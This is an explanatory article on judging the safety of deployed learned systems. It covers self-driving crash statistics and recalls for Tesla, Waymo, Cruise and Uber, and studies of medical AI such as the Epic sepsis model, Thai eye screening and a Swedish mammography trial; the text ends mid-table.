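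The choice of baseline can create an apparent benefit where none exists. Suppose every car has one crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, whether or not the software is on. If 90% of the miles driven with the software are on freeways, cars using it will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. If 30% of all miles are on freeways, the average for all cars is 3.1. The software then appears to prevent 58% of crashes, although it prevents none. Koopman's list of errors also includes comparing low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving.

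Different definitions of a crash can have as large an effect. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.61 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles and 3.77 with an injury. Counting airbag crashes for one group and injury crashes for the other would make the first group's crash rate look 57% lower, even if both groups drove identically. A fair test of Tesla's software would compare the same people supervising it and driving unaided, on similar roads, in cars of similar age and with the same definition of a crash.

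Tesla's taxi service in Austin could in time provide a more direct comparison with Waymo. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes there in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it redacts almost all other important details from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened. Teoh and colleagues limited their comparison to Waymo because other companies release little or no mileage data for their driverless cars. Without mileage, even a count of zero crashes puts no upper limit on the crash rate.

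## Crash investigations and recalls of driving software

Investigators reconstruct individual failures to learn their causes, which a fleet's crash rate doesn't show. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall. A recall of driving software usually means sending an update to every affected car. The manufacturer writes the recall report, including the explanation of the defect.

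A car may drive into a closed lane because it did not detect the cones (a failure of perception) or because it detected them but gave more weight to another hazard (a failure of priorities). If the car needs a human supervisor, the driver has also failed to step in. These failures need different repairs. For example, a better camera does not help a car that detects a flooded road but keeps driving.

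### Two early cases

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crossing.

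When the software finally detected that a crash was imminent, it waited another second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over, which would be sensible after many crashes. According to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024), government agencies found that Cruise had not been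 open with them about the dragging. Cruise lost its permits in California and stopped testing nationwide.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

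NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the software's system for detecting poor visibility missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. In further crashes revealed by Tesla's answers to the agency, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

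A short calculation shows how early a warning has to come. If a driver takes r seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, the car travels vr + v²/(2a) before it stops. At its original speed it would cover that distance in

r + v / (2a)

seconds, so the warning must come at least that long before the car would reach the obstacle. At 65 miles per hour, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, this is about 3.6 seconds, or 104 metres. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 50 metres away, a driver who reacts only when it appears will still hit it at about 61 miles per hour. The detector therefore has to react to the fog itself, before there is any obstacle to see.

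Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it sent NHTSA its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA has doubts about both the original detector and the updated one, and as of March 2026 it did not know which cars had the update.

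That month NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more recent incidents. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective, and 3.2 million is the number of cars with the software, not the number that have crashed.

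The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some went unreported as a result. The investigation also lacks a crash rate so far. Human drivers crash in fog too, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in it. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by weather (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, so outsiders can check little of this.

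In the July letter, NHTSA also asks about false alarms, which make any such detector hard to design. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired for one minute in every 1,000, and the detector catches all of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. Drivers would then get about ten false alarms for each real one, and many would learn to ignore the warning. A designer can make the detector less sensitive or the warning less intrusive, but either change makes a real danger easier to miss. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and what tests Tesla had done to check whether drivers would still notice the alert.

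The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were beyond the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter to Tesla, the agency lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

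### When the driver stops supervising

Poor visibility makes supervision harder, but drivers also miss brightly lit hazards. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an older and simpler system than FSD, had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Digital Trends (2026) reports that Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse, although the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The update made alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend Autopilot's steering if drivers repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months after the recall, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, following crashes in cars that had already received it.

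Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured the two officers inside. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

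Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active. It may have been off throughout, or the driver may have used it earlier and then overridden it, perhaps by accident. The car's data logs could show which. If FSD was driving, it drove through a marked closure at freeway speed, and the driver-monitoring system failed to stop a sleeping person from using it. If it was off, this was an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel. Digital Trends reports similar uncertainty about a June 2024 crash in Fullerton, California, in which a driver who said he was using his phone in self-driving mode hit a parked police car. Police did not confirm which system, if any, was on.

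Tesla monitors drivers' attention mainly with a cabin camera. According to its owner's manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Even a monitor that works as designed can fail to keep drivers alert, since the drivers in the month-long Autopilot study had learned to silence attention warnings by nudging the wheel.

Supervision is also limited when the car makes a sudden mistake, because even an attentive driver may have only a second or two to understand what the car is doing and correct it. NHTSA is separately investigating FSD for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that the agency had 62 complaints by December 2025, and that many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved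 erratically.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) draws on federal records that list one of the two systems as engaged in each crash. Engagement does not show that the system caused the crash, and redactions in the records make it hard for the public to find out whether it did.

### Flooded roads and school buses

Waymo's taxis have no human driver who could correct the software's mistakes or be blamed for them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. This happened during severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The car's perception worked, since it detected water that it might not be able to cross, but the car then made the wrong decision to slow down and drive on instead of stopping. In NHTSA's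 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo likewise says that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a permanent fix. Some of its taxis still entered flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

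An earlier failure shows how an update can create a new problem. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. This caused no known trouble until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing sometimes moved off because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to the new predictions, which triggered the existing rule at the wrong moment.

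Police issued 12 citations linked to this behaviour, and Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. No collisions had occurred. But a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes were more effective than the first one. The later violations may also have had other causes, a possibility NHTSA is examining.

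### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs for a closed ramp and into freeway construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

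In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report doesn't break down the seven cases by cause. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

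Installation ran from 16 to 29 June. Waymo's report gives 25 June as the date of the first return to freeways, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives July, perhaps because public rides resumed later.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The most widely seen was on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol cars were holding back traffic so that crews could clear debris. A driverless Waymo sped past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, and officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

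Waymo adjusted its limits on freeway driving that day. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, states that three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. The Californian authorities also cite three cars in a construction zone, on US Route 101, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November. These may be separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the later date is right, the first round of new limits failed within three days.

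On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. When it announced the recalls, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the one involving closed lanes, and it kept driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes.

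The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and when the junction looked clear the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the signal but did not keep the car stopped once the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed an update to address this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

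| Failure | Likely type | First remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, inattentive drivers | Supervision | Stronger alerts and checks, December 2023 | Crashes in cars with the update |
| Waymo, school buses | Priorities, after a change in prediction | Software, November 2025 | More violations, but no citations since March 2026 |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Priorities | Limits based on weather and maps, April 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
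| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Perception, priorities or both | Software, June 2026 | 11 more incidents in October and November |
| Waymo, officers' hand signals | Forgetting a signal it had understood | Software, September to November 2026 | Too early to judge |

### Fixing failures one at a time

Suppose that engineers repaired every kind of failure perfectly as soon as it appeared. The fleet would still meet kinds that nobody had seen. A standard statistical estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next failure is of a new kind at about

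n₁ / N

where N is the number of failures so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has had 100 failures, and 30 of them were the only one of their kind, then perfect repairs to everything seen so far would still leave about 30% of the original failure rate. More driving brings the figure down, but slowly if there are many rare kinds.

Waymo's record is worse than this model in one respect, because known kinds of failure recurred after a repair. An engineer sees a closed lane as one kind of situation, but in camera images it may appear as a sign at a ramp, a gap between cones or a row of patrol cars, and software that has learned to handle one of these may not recognise another. The failures on flooded roads and at school buses also involved a conflict between two reasonable aims. Raising the priority of one aim can cause problems where the other should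 take precedence, so each repair needs testing in situations the software already handled correctly.

Cars that share software can also repeat an error quickly. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo did the same. Gilboy (2024), in *Waymo AVs Recalled After Hitting Same Truck Two Separate Times Within Minutes*, reports only minor damage and no injuries. Two human drivers might also make the same mistake, but every car in a fleet has the same software flaws. However, one update can reach the entire fleet within weeks, while no recall notice could correct a bad habit in millions of human drivers.

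The June software may have helped even though incidents recurred. Waymo had 13 reported incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But its cars may have driven far more freeway miles in the autumn, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its Californian service area in August. The number of incidents per mile could therefore have fallen a great deal, as could the number per closure encountered, which would be a better measure. Waymo has not published the figures needed to check this. The incidents also came in clusters, so the totals are a poor measure of any trend.

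For the same reason, long lists of odd manoeuvres are hard to interpret. A CNN analysis in June found hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis allegedly ran red lights, ignored closures or came within inches of pedestrians, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. Both descriptions can be true, since the fleet makes half a million trips a week and its rate of serious crashes in cities is far below that of human drivers.

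### Limiting where the cars may drive

A company can also reduce harm by shrinking the operating domain until a fix is ready. Waymo did this within a day of both the April flood and the May closures, without waiting to find the cause. A car that stays off the freeway cannot hit a worker in a freeway construction zone, whatever is wrong with its software. California's action was narrow for the same reason. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the state restrict one part of a driverless service, so it could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its city rides.

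Such limits work best when they depend on something the operator always knows, such as road type, which is on the map. The operator may not know whether a lane is closed on a given night or a street is under water, so a restriction based on those conditions requires the same kind of knowledge that the car lacked. That may be why a complete halt on freeways succeeded where Waymo's narrower measures had failed. The drawbacks of a halt include longer journeys and the loss of any safety benefit if passengers drive themselves instead.

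Tesla leaves more of the judgment about when its software can drive safely to its customers. In a post that NHTSA has asked it to justify, the company wrote that FSD is not limited to particular highways or conditions. A driver in thickening fog therefore has to decide when the system can no longer drive safely, and the detector that should help is under investigation.

Before California lifts its ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It is still testing on freeways outside the state with trained staff behind the wheel, which can provide the evidence at less risk. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at fewer than one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic that applies to a clean mileage record. The closures would have to be varied, because repeated passes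 through the same few sites would mostly retest the same situations.

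## Studies of AI in hospitals and health advice

A hospital can check a learned system more directly than a taxi company can, because most patients eventually get a diagnosis that shows whether the system was right. Hospitals can measure a model's accuracy through external validation on patients from another place or time, or through a silent test, in which the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. Neither method shows whether patients do better, because that depends on what staff do with the output. A randomised trial can, by comparing patients whose doctors use the system with similar patients whose doctors don't. Such trials are scarce. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies in which deep learning supposedly matched or beat clinicians. Few of those studies followed patients forward in time, and fewer still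 were randomised.

### Accuracy at new hospitals

Many radiology algorithms, not just chest X-ray networks, lose accuracy at a new hospital. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on images from a new source. About 81% performed worse on those images. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for roughly half of the 86, and by at least 0.10 for a quarter of them.

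*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe drop in performance on images from new sites. The study tested three networks trained on Duke University mammograms to classify the edge of a lump, which is a clue to whether it is cancerous. The main network's AUC, a ranking measure, was 0.95 on held-out Duke images, 0.63 on images from Emory University and 0.70 on images from the company iCAD. The other two networks fell by similar amounts. The AUC for predicting cancer itself fell by 0.12 on average, but the Emory images came from only 58 women, and the confidence intervals for the different sites overlapped.

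The main network was still using the right part of the image. At all three sites, at least 92% of its strongest activity lay within the lump, so a doctor who checked only which region it highlighted would have seen nothing wrong. Moffett and colleagues blame shifts in the data and the small datasets. The labels may also have contributed, because a single radiologist classified the edges in the Duke training images, and radiologists elsewhere may distinguish "indistinct" from "spiculated" edges differently.

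During the pandemic, many teams published models without testing them well enough to reveal such problems. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a review of 232 models for diagnosing Covid or predicting its course, which rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias. In other words, the study methods could have made a model look better than it was, for example by leaving out patients who were still in hospital. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) examined 62 papers on detecting Covid from X-rays and CT scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. A model with a poor rating may still work, but its published accuracy is weak evidence that it does.

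### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have also put models into daily use before outsiders had tested them. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, which plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software covers more than half of American patients, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a probability. It is much simpler than a deep network but depends on its training data in the same way.

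In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
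| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays. The model caught 33% of these cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. The share of alerts that were right is therefore

(prevalence × sensitivity) / (share of stays with an alert) = (0.066 × 0.33) / 0.18 ≈ 12%

Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert in each stay. Alerts went off in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of the others, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to only 12%.

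The most useful alerts concern patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic pointed to these 183 patients in its reply. The company also argued that Wong and colleagues had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before use, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag many patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than the 67% of cases already missed. The choice of threshold does not affect the study's other main result, an AUC of 0.63, because AUC measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds.

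Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the 2021 study, attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them.

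A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital tested this explanation by leaving out scores from later in the stay. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The record contained signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which is the same kind of data leakage as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

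The Epic sepsis model's performance varied elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, with a median warning of zero minutes. Across nine other hospitals, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

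Conditions also changed over time. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling routine operations. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because the remaining patients were sicker on average, but staff still had more alerts to deal with at an already difficult time.

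### Were the records at fault?

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the hospital's records, not the model, were to blame for the Michigan result. On this account, the records were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with laboratory values and vital signs entered late or in fields the model could not read. A doctor relying on the same records would have had the same trouble, so the remedy would be to improve the data rather than the model.

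Santoro offers no evidence that this happened in Michigan, and Singh points to how Epic defined sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) later compared Epic's original model with its 2022 replacement on the same patients at four health systems, including Michigan's. The AUC improved at every site, from a range of 0.65 to 0.84 with the old model to 0.82 to 0.92 with the new one. The new model could not have done so much better with the same records if their poor quality had made good predictions impossible.

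Missing data still limit the new model. It cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. The model had also been adapted to each hospital's past records, so part of its advantage over the old model may come from learning how each hospital keeps records. In that case, the old model failed because it did not match the hospitals' record-keeping, and changing either the model or the record-keeping could have fixed the problem.

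### The second version

The new model combines many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum. Epic trained it on an international definition of sepsis that requires both a suspected infection and organ damage. For each health system, the 2026 study set the alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Median warning before clinicians acted |
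|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. A threshold of 37 works for Emory, but in Michigan it would miss many of the sepsis cases that a threshold of 14 detects. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee more accurate alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because only 1.8% of its patients in the study had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

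The study could have overestimated the model's performance, because staff saw the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests this effect was small.

A silent test, in which no one sees the model's scores, avoids the problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new model this way on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.89 for the sepsis definition it was trained on, 0.94 for the one American hospitals use to report quality, and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore publish quite different figures for the same model and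 patients.

Easy cases also contributed a lot to the AUC of 0.89. In about two-thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among admitted patients, the group in which doctors most need help, the AUC was 0.75. At a threshold that caught 82% of all sepsis cases, the model flagged about one visit in five, and 11% of its alerts were correct. At every threshold, fewer than half of the alerts were correct.

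A model's measured performance also depends on whether a study evaluates it by patient or by individual prediction. Most studies use each patient's highest score during the stay. A patient who stays for two weeks gets more than 1,300 scores, and a high one on any day counts as a success if sepsis follows, even much later. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new model when judged by patient and 0.62 when judged by individual prediction. The second figure is the relevant one for a nurse looking at the current score.

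The new model largely no longer relies on doctors' existing suspicions. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues found that its accuracy did not fall when they used only scores from before a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. Its AUC did fall to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign of suspicion. In the four-site study, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 for scores from before clinicians had acted. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

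It is uncertain whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. However, the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment doesn't improve. A trial that randomly assigned patients or wards to receive alerts could separate this effect from any benefit of the alerts.

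### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An accurate model can also fail because of the conditions in which staff have to use it. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if nobody treats it in time. A neural network can look for this damage in a photograph. In *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026) consider this the use of AI in eye care closest to being ready for clinics. By 2016, a Google network had matched American eye specialists on stored photographs.

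Google then tried its system in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and often waited weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. The network could give a result in minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what Google's researchers saw in 11 clinics. Many had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. Google had designed the system to reject poor images instead of guessing, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

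With one photograph per eye, a 21% rejection rate means that between 21% and 42% of patients had at least one rejected picture, depending on how often both of a patient's pictures were rejected. The clinics told these patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses thought the rejected pictures were readable. Declining to answer is a sensible precaution when a person nearby can take over, but in these clinics the nearest such person could be hours away.

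The network's readings were more reliable than the workflow around it. In a later study at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients. The system caught 91% of those whose sight was in danger, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same photographs, and had a similar false-alarm rate. The first study relied on clinic observations and interviews with nurses, so it could find problems that accuracy figures would not show, but it could not measure how many patients those problems harmed.

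### Recalls and injury reports

Most products never get this kind of scrutiny. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis of AI devices cleared by the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, which found that most were cleared using old records from a single site. Later problems show up in recalls and in reports of malfunctions and injuries.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices cleared by late 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalled devices had often reached the market without clinical testing. These figures suggest that testing before sale misses some faults that appear soon after a device is in use. They do not show how often the learned component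 caused the recall, because a device that contains a neural network can also be recalled for a faulty cable or a bug in its ordinary code.

In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before its maker added machine learning in 2021, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured, and two of them had strokes after surgeons damaged an artery. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

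The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the new software caused injuries. Anyone can file a report, and the FDA does not confirm each one. More importantly, nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons had used the system 1,000 times before the change and 12,000 times after it, 8 and 100 reports would both be about 0.8% of operations. Surgeons also injure arteries in sinus surgery without any navigation system. To establish the cause, investigators would need the injury rate in similar operations without the new software. They would also need the device's logs, to compare the position on the screen with the instrument's actual position. The true number of injuries could also be higher than the reports suggest, since a surgeon who attributes an injury to their own error has no reason to report the device.

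### Chatbots and urgent symptoms

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they contact a doctor. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Within weeks, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each with 16 variations in details such as the patient's sex or a relative's opinion, and had the chatbot choose how soon the patient needed care.

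The system recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but in 52% of the emergency tests it recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. For example, it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to recommend less urgent care if a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* disputes what this test measured and reports much better results for newer models. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot choose from fixed options and had not let it ask questions. When other models were restricted in the same way, some chose a less urgent option for cases in which they recommended emergency care in their own words. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misleads its users.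 The failures still matter to any company that builds a product around such fixed choices, for instance to sort patients into queues.

Neither test involved patients. The trial by Bean and colleagues showed that people can do worse with a model than the model does alone, partly because they leave out symptoms. But people who feel very ill may also ignore bad advice. A good test would follow real users and count both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies.

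### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence in favour of a deployed medical AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

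This cut the reading work by 44%. If a share h of examinations gets two readings and the rest get one, the work falls by (1 − h) / 2, so a 44% cut implies that about one examination in eight got a second reading.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts.

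| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
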